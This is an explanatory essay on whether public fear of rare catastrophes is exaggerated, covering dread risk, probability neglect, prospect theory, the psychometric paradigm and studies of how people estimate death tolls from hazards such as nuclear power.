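# Dread, probability neglect and whether fear of catastrophe is exaggerated

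## What it means to say that fear of catastrophe is inflated

Cars kill far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet many people dread nuclear power and think little about the risk of driving. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article on the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic, links the difference to features that a death count doesn't measure. People see nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic, and driving raises few of those worries. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied such contrasts since the 1970s.

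A common reading of the evidence is that people fear rare disasters more than they should. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, wrote of "excessive reactions to low-probability risks of catastrophe". If that holds for catastrophes in general, and not only for nuclear power, worry about a pandemic, a nuclear war or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control might come more from how people handle frightening possibilities than from the danger itself. Whether the evidence supports such a broad conclusion depends first on what "inflated" means.

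### Belief, choice and value

A person's fear can be inflated in at least three senses. She may overestimate a disaster's probability, given the evidence. She may know the right probability but overweight it, letting it count for too much in her decisions. (Psychologists call a stated probability's influence on a choice its decision weight.) Or she may care more about one kind of death than another, so that fifty people who die together in an explosion trouble her more than fifty who die separately on the roads.

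An example shows how these differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. Suppose a town has to accept one of these risks for a year, the first from a bad road junction and the second from a chemical depot that might explode. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives 0.001 expected deaths for the junction and 0.0005 for the depot. By that measure the depot is half as dangerous, but Ruth, Karim and Elsa all choose the junction.

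Ruth thinks the depot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. Karim accepts the figure of 1 in 100,000, but he is as afraid as he should be if the chance were 1 in 10,000. Elsa also accepts 1 in 100,000 and gives it its proper weight, but she counts each death in a mass accident as ten times as bad as a death on its own.

| | Chance of explosion, as believed | Weight of that chance in the choice | Badness of each of the 50 deaths | Total for the depot |
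|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going by expected deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Ruth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Karim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Elsa | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005 |

All three arrive at 0.005, so an observer who saw only their votes could not tell them apart. Convincing safety records would change Ruth's mind but not Karim's or Elsa's. To distinguish Karim from Elsa, the observer could ask which is worse, a hundred certain deaths one at a time or fifty certain deaths in a single blast. Karim would pick the hundred, since he has no small probability left to overweight. Elsa would pick the blast, because she counts its fifty deaths as five hundred.

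Errors of belief and errors of choice can also offset each other. Someone who overestimates a probability tenfold, then gives that belief a tenth of its proper weight, makes the same choice as a well-informed and consistent person. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) investigated whether people do something similar. Szollosi and colleagues later re-examined the apparent conflict between belief and choice.

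The three also differ in how clearly they count as mistakes. Ruth is wrong about a fact. Karim is wrong only if there is a correct way to weigh probabilities. Expected utility theory supplies one, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, described that theory as the generally accepted model of rational choice but denied that people follow it. Some philosophers and economists doubt that it is the only reasonable rule, so the case against Karim is a little weaker than the case against Ruth. Elsa may not be mistaken at all. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, thinks that strong emotion often leads the public astray, but he grants that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard.

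### Hazard, probability and expected loss

A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes the likelihood that the source will do harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean as an example. It is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk is great for someone crossing it in a rowboat and small for a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Two people can therefore agree about a hazard, such as the radioactive material inside a reactor, and disagree about the risk because one trusts the safeguards more than the other.

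"Probability" can mean a frequency, the share of repeated trials that turn out a certain way, or a degree of belief, and the dispute over inflated fear depends partly on which is meant. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word for degrees of belief and used frequencies to define the scale. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence a blindfolded person should have of drawing number 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Anyone can then use the same number for a horse race that will happen only once. A probability in this sense needs no record of past cases, so people can speak of the probability of a disaster that has never occurred.

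Overestimation is harder to prove for an unprecedented catastrophe than for road deaths. Road deaths have a frequency, which a researcher can compare with a person's guess. An unprecedented catastrophe has none, so the guess can only be compared with somebody else's degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this. They gave the example of a man in Los Angeles with a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They thought that attempts to pin down an absolute risk always end in some other observer's perceived risk. But they did not conclude that all probabilities are equally good, and they quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probability. A belief can therefore be too high for the evidence that a person has, even where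 no frequency exists.

Experts disagree about whether every danger has a usable probability. Sunstein does not criticize people who cannot assign probabilities, and allows that they might do well to focus on the worst outcome. Kaplan and Garrick thought it a misunderstanding to say that a shortage of data prevents people from assigning a probability, because probability exists to handle exactly that situation. Someone who prepares for the worst from a wholly new technology may be doing nothing wrong on Sunstein's view, but Kaplan and Garrick would still expect her to estimate the probability.

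Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 is an expected loss of 90 cents. If several outcomes are possible, their expected losses are added together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influential 1975 reactor safety study introduced this quantity into risk analysis as the meaning of "risk", and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Most research on inflated fear compares fear with expected loss, openly or not. When a researcher says that people worry too much about terrorism and too little about driving, "too much" usually means out of proportion to expected deaths.

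Measuring a risk by its expected deaths is useful. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which an individual may sensibly ignore. If 200 million people face that risk, the expected toll is 400 deaths, which a regulator should not ignore.

Still, the yardstick can be disputed on several grounds. Kaplan and Garrick called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates an unlikely enormous accident with a likely minor one. A 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths and a one in a million chance of a million deaths both give an expected loss of one death, but hardly anyone regards them as the same situation. Kaplan and Garrick instead defined risk as a list of everything that might go wrong, with the probability and consequence of each. The list can be used to draw a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. The risk analyst Elisabeth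 Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. An average loses the information about the far end of that distribution, where catastrophes lie.

There are separate moral objections to judging risks only by expected deaths. Such a count has no place for Elsa's special aversion to large disasters, or for fairness. In the encyclopedia's example, one option exposes a single person to a 90 per cent chance of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so the count favours concentrating the risk on one person. It also leaves out whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them, which is one way driving and living beside a reactor seem to differ.

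Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900 pays over a hundred times the expected loss, and Sunstein is willing to attribute this to a strong dislike of risk. But he thinks no such dislike can excuse paying the same $100 when the chance is 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss is less than a cent. Paying an amount that does not change with the probability is good evidence that a person has stopped attending to probability, while merely paying more than the expected loss is not.

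A catastrophic risk is a risk whose worst outcome would kill or ruin a very large number of people. Writers set different lower limits on that number. Someone writing about terrorism may count an attack with a few thousand victims, but someone writing about human extinction would not. No catastrophe in written history was much larger than the Second World War, which killed 60 million people according to *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The same paper puts deaths from the 1918 influenza at 25 to 50 million.

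### The research behind the claim, and its opposite

Three bodies of work supply most of the evidence. Slovic and his fellow psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate many activities and technologies by how voluntary, controllable and dreadful they were, among other qualities. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, led to a map of hazards with two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. Kahneman and Tversky studied choices between gambles. In their prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability, and they generally give small probabilities too much weight. Sunstein contributed the idea of probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome is with little or no regard to how likely it is.

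The last two theories make different predictions, although someone who neglects probability will also give a tiny chance far too much weight. In prospect theory the weight depends on the probability, and nothing in the theory suggests that it should vary much with the kind of harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser stress this point in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. Probability neglect is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence, because it implies that a 1 per cent chance of something horrifying should move people differently from a 1 per cent chance of an equally unwelcome loss of money.

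Other writers worry that people fear catastrophe too little. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued that people may tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Some of the main theories leave room for both too much fear and too little. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) allows that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. Sunstein's account also allows for neglect, since someone who pays no attention to likelihood may treat a real risk as if it did not exist. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* he worried about both hysteria and neglect. We therefore cannot predict from these theories alone which of the two a given catastrophe will provoke.

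### Why the kind of study matters

The methods differ in which of Ruth, Karim and Elsa they can detect. Ratings of risk detect all three but can't distinguish between them. People who give nuclear power a high score for "riskiness" may believe that accidents are likely, or they may be expressing a dislike of involuntary and catastrophic harm, and there is no correct rating to compare their answers with. Estimates of annual deaths can be checked, at least for hazards with good records. A researcher can use them to detect Ruth's error, but not to learn how Karim would act or what Elsa values.

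Experimenters who state the probabilities rule out Ruth's error, provided that participants believe what they read. Stated gambles are therefore the natural place to look for overweighting. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their own method, which relied on hypothetical choices, assumed that people know how they would behave and have no reason to disguise it. Laboratory gambles for real money usually involve small stakes and many near-identical repetitions, which makes it hard to generalise from them. In field data the stakes are real, but researchers cannot adequately measure what probabilities people had in mind.

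A study's design also affects how its results can be interpreted. Suppose one group sees a risk of 1 in 100,000, another sees a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, and both offer the same amount to eliminate it. They may be indifferent to probability, or they may have no feel for such numbers in isolation but would tell them apart immediately if they saw both.

Behaviour after a real disaster is even harder to interpret. One of Sunstein's opening cases concerns travellers who avoid flying after a crash. Some of them admit that the risk is exceedingly small but refuse to fly partly because they do not want to be anxious during the flight. They are not overestimating the risk, and they are not clearly overweighting it either, because the anxiety is almost certain and a reasonable person might accept some inconvenience to avoid it. An economist who counted only empty seats could not distinguish these travellers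 from people who overestimate or overweight the risk.

Surveys and forecasts about unprecedented events have a different weakness. There is no death count for an AI catastrophe, so researchers can only compare different groups' probabilities, or one group's answers to differently worded questions. These comparisons can show that answers are unstable or contradictory, but researchers would need an independent estimate of the danger to show that the answers are too high.

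## Rating studies of dread and unfamiliarity

The psychometric paradigm grew out of an attempt to work out how much risk society should accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared records of the risks and benefits of various activities, and concluded that people accept more risk for the same benefit when they choose the risk. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who later became a persistent critic of the field, thought this a "good bad" paper because its faults were plain enough to make others want to do better (Sjöberg, 2002, *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*). In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed people instead of relying on records.

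### The 1978 study

The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The researchers gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, skiing, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) later repeated the study with almost the same wording, so we know the task in some detail.

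One group judged risks and another judged benefits. The risk group was asked to consider the risk of dying from each activity, including less obvious deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so an item twice as risky got 20. The benefit group scored benefits the same way, ignoring risks. Both groups then judged whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. In 1978, about half of all the answers were that the activity should be safer.

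In the last part everyone rated every activity on nine seven-point scales. These asked:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
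- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers then averaged the 76 people's ratings of each activity on each scale, producing a table of 30 activities by nine scales. The row for nuclear power showed the group's average ratings of it, but not whether the members had agreed.

### From nine scales to two factors

Some of the nine columns largely repeat each other. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 data, hazards that are poorly known to the people exposed are usually also poorly known to science. The correlation is 0.85, where 1 means that two columns rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Factor analysis uses this overlap to describe each hazard with fewer numbers. Similarly, a teacher with marks in nine subjects might notice that pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, and that those who do well in French also do well in history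 and literature. She could then describe each pupil with two numbers and lose little information.

Factor analysis of hazard ratings finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much of the variation among the 30 activities as possible. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each combination is called a factor, and the correlation between a scale and a factor is called a loading. Researchers name a factor after the scales that load heavily on it, so the names are a matter of judgement.

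Fox-Glassman and Weber give the loadings for both studies:

| High end of the scale | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
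| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the nine scales in 1978 and 84 per cent in 2013, though the factors themselves differed slightly. In 1978 gut-level dread loaded about equally on both, and control was grouped with the scales for unknown risk. Fischhoff and his colleagues called their factors "technological risk" and "severity". Dread risk in the now usual sense, which combines dread, catastrophe, fatality and lack of control, emerged in later studies.

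Some of the change may come from how the factors were rotated rather than from people's opinions. Rotating both factors together, like the axes of a graph, changes every loading but not how well the factors fit the data. The finding that two dimensions are enough is therefore more reliable than any claim about which scale belongs to which dimension.

### The map of 81 hazards

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made the two dimensions famous with a map of 81 hazards, which he derived from ratings of 18 characteristics. Dread risk increases from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste are at the upper right because people see them as both dreaded and poorly understood. Nuclear war is far to the right but lower down, since people understand its effects fairly well. Microwave ovens are at the upper left, and bicycles at the lower left.

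A hazard's position from left to right predicted a good deal. The more dread risk people attached to a hazard, the riskier they rated it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Its position on the other axis mattered less. In related work with long lists of hazards, Slovic and his colleagues also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, calculated that the three factors together accounted for 76 to 79 per cent of the variance in average ratings of riskiness. (At 100 per cent, the factors would predict the averages perfectly.)

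Experts seemed to judge risk differently. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) could predict the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly from those groups' ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths. The experts' risk ratings closely followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Many readers concluded that experts see the real risk, while emotion distorts the public's view of it.

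Sjöberg objected that the "experts" were a very small group of professional risk assessors who rated everything from contraceptives to mountain climbing, and that nobody is an expert on all of these. When he and others studied specialists in a particular field, their ratings had much the same structure as the public's, but were lower for the risks they were responsible for. Nuclear engineers thought nuclear power much safer than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same as the public did. The gap between experts and the public may therefore partly reflect the experts' position as well as their knowledge, so it is not a reliable measure of how wrong the public is.

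### Later samples and newer hazards

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions, leaving 33 to judge the risks of 30 activities and 42 to judge the benefits. The rankings had hardly changed since 1978, with a rank correlation between the old and new lists of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns now ranked as the riskiest, followed by nuclear power. Nuclear power had been an outlier on unknown risk in 1978 and now ranked only tenth of the 30 on that measure, but participants still rated it near the catastrophic end of a seven-point scale, at 5.97.

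The link between rated risk and the wish for more safety did not replicate. In 1978 the activities people rated riskiest were also those they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero with 30 activities. Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating and on average considered that risk about acceptable. They rated motor vehicles less risky but wanted them five to eight times safer. The sample was small, and the League was an environmentally minded group that may have had stricter standards than most people. Still, we shouldn't assume that people who rate a risk as high want action to reduce it.

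When Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted average risk ratings from the two factors, more dread went with a higher rating but, surprisingly, more unknown risk went with a *lower* one. The two effects were about equal in size. For example, people rated smoking, police work and fire fighting, which are old and well understood, as very risky. In a second analysis, which used the nine scales separately, newer hazards were rated as riskier when the other scales were held constant. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the study covered only 30 activities and the nine scales overlap heavily. The study gives little support to the idea that people generally rate a hazard as riskier because it is unfamiliar.

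Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had a much larger sample of 382. They shortened the list to 24 activities, nine of them new and related to current concerns such as global warming and fake news. Dread risk and unknown risk appeared again in the averaged data, even with the new hazards, but the data for individuals gave only modest support for the two-factor structure.

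*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used three datasets on how Americans saw COVID-19, the COVID-19 vaccines, the 2022 mpox outbreak and the mpox vaccines. For all four subjects, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together on one factor, and ignorance among the public and among scientists grouped together on another. But for two of the subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. These results need not match Slovic's map, because they reflect differences between people rating the same subject, whereas his map reflects differences between the average ratings of different hazards. The core of dread risk seems to hold in both, but control and voluntariness, which moved between factors from 1978 to 2013, are less closely tied to it.

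### Rated risk and rated benefit

The 1978 study was meant to compare risks with benefits, and it found little systematic relation between them. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found almost none, with a correlation of about 0.07 across the 30 activities. But many other studies have found that people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less useful. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, who had each participant rate both risks and benefits, report a very strong inverse relationship in the individual data.

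Averaging ratings across people can hide a link of this kind. Suppose Nadia gives nuclear power 2 out of 10 for risk and 8 for benefit, and gives pesticides 8 for risk and 2 for benefit. Tom's ratings are the other way round. Both give the technology they rate as riskier a lower score for benefit. But each technology averages 5 for both risk and benefit, so the averages don't show the link.

Psychologists usually explain the link by the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their general feeling about it. If they like nuclear power, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low, and if they dislike it they do the reverse. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by telling people about a technology's risks or its benefits, but not both. Participants who read that its benefits were high rated its risk lower, although they had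 learned nothing new about the risk. A 2021 replication with samples from the United States and Britain found nearly identical effects.

The team behind that replication also planned a registered replication of the 1978 study, in which reviewers assessed the design before any data were collected. *Reply to decision letter reviews*, the team's response to its referees, argues that the two earlier studies were poorly designed to find the inverse link. They compared average ratings across only a few dozen activities, too few to detect a relation unless it was unusually strong. With 30 activities, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to pass the usual test of significance. The new plan called for 1,000 people in three groups, one to rate risks, one to rate benefits and one to rate both, so that the team could look for the link within the third group. It kept only 14 of the original 30 items and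 added some on COVID-19. The team predicted an inverse link, but the plan contains no data, so it criticizes the earlier method without adding evidence for the affect heuristic.

Finucane's experiment comes closer than most rating studies to showing a mistake in how people judge risk, because a technology's usefulness is usually poor evidence of its safety. But if disliking a technology can raise its rated risk, liking it can lower the rating, so a popular technology may seem safer than it is.

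### How much the factors explain

Sjöberg's best-known objection is to the averaging of ratings. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he grants that the psychometric model is probably the leading contender in the field, but estimates that it explains only about 20 per cent of the variance in unaveraged data. Its supporters had reported 60 per cent or more.

Both figures can be true of the same people. Suppose a fifth of the variance in individual ratings comes from opinions that everyone shares, and the rest from personal quirks. If dread predicts the shared part perfectly, it explains 20 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 76 people cancels out most of the quirks, shrinking their variance to a seventy-sixth of what it was. The shared part, and therefore dread, then accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance in the averages.

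Several studies that did not average the ratings produced figures close to Sjöberg's. Willis and colleagues report that Gardner and Gould asked people in two American states about six hazards and analysed each hazard separately. Four characteristics explained an average of 29 per cent of the differences between people's risk ratings, from 14 per cent for nuclear weapons to 46 per cent for handguns. Sjöberg's own study of 36 hazards gave an average of 22 per cent. When Slovic and his colleagues reanalysed their earlier data without averaging the ratings, the correlation between dread and rated risk fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19.

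Willis and his colleagues, who included Fischhoff, replied that these studies had stopped averaging ratings across people but had also stopped comparing hazards. The original researchers had tried to explain why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, while the critics were trying to explain why some people rate nuclear power as riskier than others do. A theory may explain differences between hazards well even if it explains differences between people badly.

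The team separated the two changes by having 30 people rate 34 ecological hazards on 17 characteristics, then analysing the same data in four ways. The table gives the share of the variance in overall risk ratings that three factors explained. The figures for individual ratings are means over many separate analyses.

| | Comparing hazards | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ratings | 81% | 66% |
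| Individual ratings | 62% | 48% |

Averaging did inflate the figure, but much less than Sjöberg had suggested. Within a single person's ratings, three factors still explained 62 per cent of the variance on average, with individuals ranging from 22 to 87 per cent. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, repeated the exercise in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards. They found that analysing unaveraged ratings and switching the focus from hazards to people each lowered the explained variance by similar amounts.

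The reply is a good one, but the 62 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the factors explain individuals' ratings. Willis and his colleagues extracted a separate set of factors for each participant, so the factors' meanings differed between people. When they used one common set to predict individuals' ratings of ecological risk, the explained share fell from 67 to 46 per cent. Rating some of the characteristics they used, such as how destructive a hazard's effects are, is also close to rating the risk itself.

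In *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) surveyed 131 residents of Norwich in England and analysed the answers both with and without averaging across people. Some of the strong correlations between characteristics disappeared at the individual level, as one would expect if the two-dimensional map is partly a product of averaging. Most characteristics still had the expected relation to rated risk, but the relation was complicated for lack of knowledge among the people exposed.

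Sjöberg also thought the list of characteristics was incomplete. He proposed adding "tampering with nature", which absorbed the effect of dread in some of his data. Other psychologists have suggested adding morality and disputed evidence. In one survey, 418 people from a household sample and 88 students rated 24 societal risks on 23 scales, including how reprehensible each risk was and how controversial the evidence about it was. Moral disapproval merged with dread into one dimension, though each separately helped predict rated risk. Disputed evidence formed its own dimension but predicted little, and so did unknown risk. If dread is partly moral disapproval, some apparent fear of a technology may be an objection to it.

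Sjöberg's *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* dismisses the many replications as irrelevant to the model's validity, on the grounds that almost all of them used the same misleading method. This is too harsh for the studies of individuals, which changed the method and still found many of the same relations. The criticism is stronger against repeated factor analyses of averages, because researchers who choose similar scales and average the answers in the same way should expect a similar map, whether or not it describes how any one person thinks.

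### Correlation and error

The correlations in these studies, even if secure, would not show that people fear anything too much. Multiplying every risk rating by ten, or halving it, would leave the correlation with dread unchanged. A public that underrated every danger on the list could therefore produce the same map as one that overrated them all. The ratings also don't measure the absolute level of perceived risk, because participants score each activity against the least risky one. The highest average risk rating was 250 in 1978 and 77 in 2013, but people may have come to see the safest items as riskier rather than become less afraid.

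It is also uncertain whether dread causes perceived risk or results from it. Sjöberg thinks perceived risk more probably causes dread, although researchers often write as if dread makes people rate a hazard as risky. A woman who reads the inspection reports on a local chemical plant and concludes that it may well explode will probably come to dread it. She will then rate both dread and risk high because of what she has learned, and she may be right about the danger.

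Some of the characteristics are part of the danger itself. Someone who judged risk strictly by expected deaths would still have to consider how many people an accident could kill and how likely it was to be fatal. She would tend to rate lethal hazards as riskier, other things being equal, and so contribute to the correlation that others cite as a sign of emotion. Control is harder to classify, because a careful motorcyclist is safer than a careless one but may also overrate his own skill.

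People don't all mean the same thing by "risk", either. Sjöberg reports that those who define it mainly by consequences give higher ratings than those who define it mainly by probability. He also found that people usually rate a risk to others as greater than the same risk to themselves. The difference is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. When the question doesn't specify whose risk to rate, people seem to think of others. So two people with the same beliefs about reactor accidents could give nuclear power quite different ratings.

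The instructions in the 1978 study specified the risk of dying, but lay people's ratings were still only moderately related to annual deaths. Researchers had to ask people to estimate the number of deaths to learn whether they had misjudged the death tolls or were also considering something else.

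## Whether dreaded hazards are overestimated or valued differently

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well people could estimate US death tolls from 41 causes. They first showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters. Participants said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. They usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. For example, the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about twenty times as many.

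Another 74 students estimated yearly deaths directly. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were about right. The table gives each group's geometric mean, a kind of average that a few extreme guesses don't distort much.

| Cause | Recorded deaths a year | Estimate, group told about motor accidents | Estimate, group told about electrocution |
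|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Infectious hepatitis | 677 | 907 | 328 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated most of the rare causes of death and underestimated most of the common ones. Lichtenstein and her colleagues drew a curve through the estimates to represent this tendency, then looked for causes that lay well above or below it. Tornadoes, floods, botulism and homicide lay above, while diabetes, stroke and asthma lay below. The students guessed less than half the true number of homicides, but the researchers still counted homicide among the most overestimated causes because the guess was high compared with those for other causes of similar frequency.

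The distance from the curve is the better test of whether dread distorts beliefs about deaths. Thirteen staff at a research institute estimated how many people die in a typical fatal episode of each cause. Six of the seven causes with the highest estimates were among the ten that students had most overestimated relative to the curve; the exception was collisions between cars and trains. This suggests that people exaggerate the toll of hazards that kill several people together. But only tornadoes and floods had estimates much above two deaths, and the list included nothing like nuclear power or terrorism.

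### How much of the pattern comes from fear

People can overestimate deaths from botulism without being afraid of it. Someone who is unsure how many people a cause kills will sensibly guess a number closer to the middle of the range. If she thinks 1,000 deaths is typical, she might guess 100 for a cause that kills 10 people and 10,000 for one that kills 100,000, which is ten times too high for the rare cause and ten times too low for the common one. This is a form of regression to the mean, and estimates cluster more tightly around the average when people know less. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, accept that it partly explains why people usually overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

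Lichtenstein and her colleagues found some evidence of this themselves when they gave students the same task with pairs of occupations and pairs of English words. The students' ratios were a little too close together for occupations but not for words, which they come across constantly. Fear can't explain the result for occupations, because people don't dread upholsterers or other workers.

*Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested four explanations of how people judge which of two risks kills more people. The two that did best, almost equally well, were that people go by the cases they can recall, and that they have a fair sense of the frequencies but their estimates regress towards the average. If both explanations fit the answers, the answers alone can't show that vivid memories cause people's errors.

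The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. As the table shows, students who had heard the figure for motor accidents overestimated deaths from hepatitis, and those who had heard the figure for electrocution underestimated them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports a more extreme case. People who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people caught it in a normal year and were asked how many died, and their answers were equivalent to 6 per 100,000.

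Armantier (2006) reports that later experiments consistently found people overestimating deaths from rare causes and underestimating deaths from common ones. Researchers' interpretation of this pattern has changed, however. *Dead Reckoning* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2003) notes that early researchers compared average beliefs with the total number of deaths. It also describes reanalyses, including one by Benjamin and Dougan, in which beliefs depended strongly on how many years of life a cause takes and how much it threatens the respondent's own age group. A student who thinks accidents kill about as many people as disease is badly wrong about the country, but she may be generalising from people of her own age.

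The researchers' other main explanation was news coverage. In the Oregon newspaper they examined, reports of homicide deaths outnumbered reports of suicides by almost ten to one, although suicide killed more people. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) said that the only evidence for this explanation came from the 1978 study, and that its psychologist Thorsten Pachur had disproved it.

### Nuclear power in an average year and a disastrous one

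People feared nuclear power even though they did not think it killed many in an ordinary year. Fischhoff recalls being puzzled that its strong opponents put its annual death toll very low, much as technical experts did. So he and his colleagues also asked about a disastrous year. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

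Asking only about average years could have made the fear seem unrelated to deaths, because most people would take "an average year" to mean one without a disaster, whereas expected loss has to include the disasters. If an accident that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, even though most years pass without any. If the chance is 1 in 2,000,000, it is one death every twenty years. Respondents estimated the size of the disaster but not its probability, so their answers don't show whether they overestimated the expected loss.

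According to *Facts vs. Fears*, opponents of nuclear power thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetimes and could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year with a hundred reactors running. The death estimates are not quite comparable, because "prompt" excludes later cancer deaths, which the opponents may have counted. Still, the opponents clearly disagreed with the study about facts as well as values.

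It is harder to say who was right. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The nuclear critic John Holdren argued that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis makes its tiny probabilities meaningless. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts missed a fault, and the fault would give the accident a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes a yearly chance of 1 in a million, twice the official figure. Holdren's argument doesn't support the opponents' estimate either, but it does mean that rejecting the official estimate isn't enough to show that they were wrong.

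### What experts and lay people meant by risk

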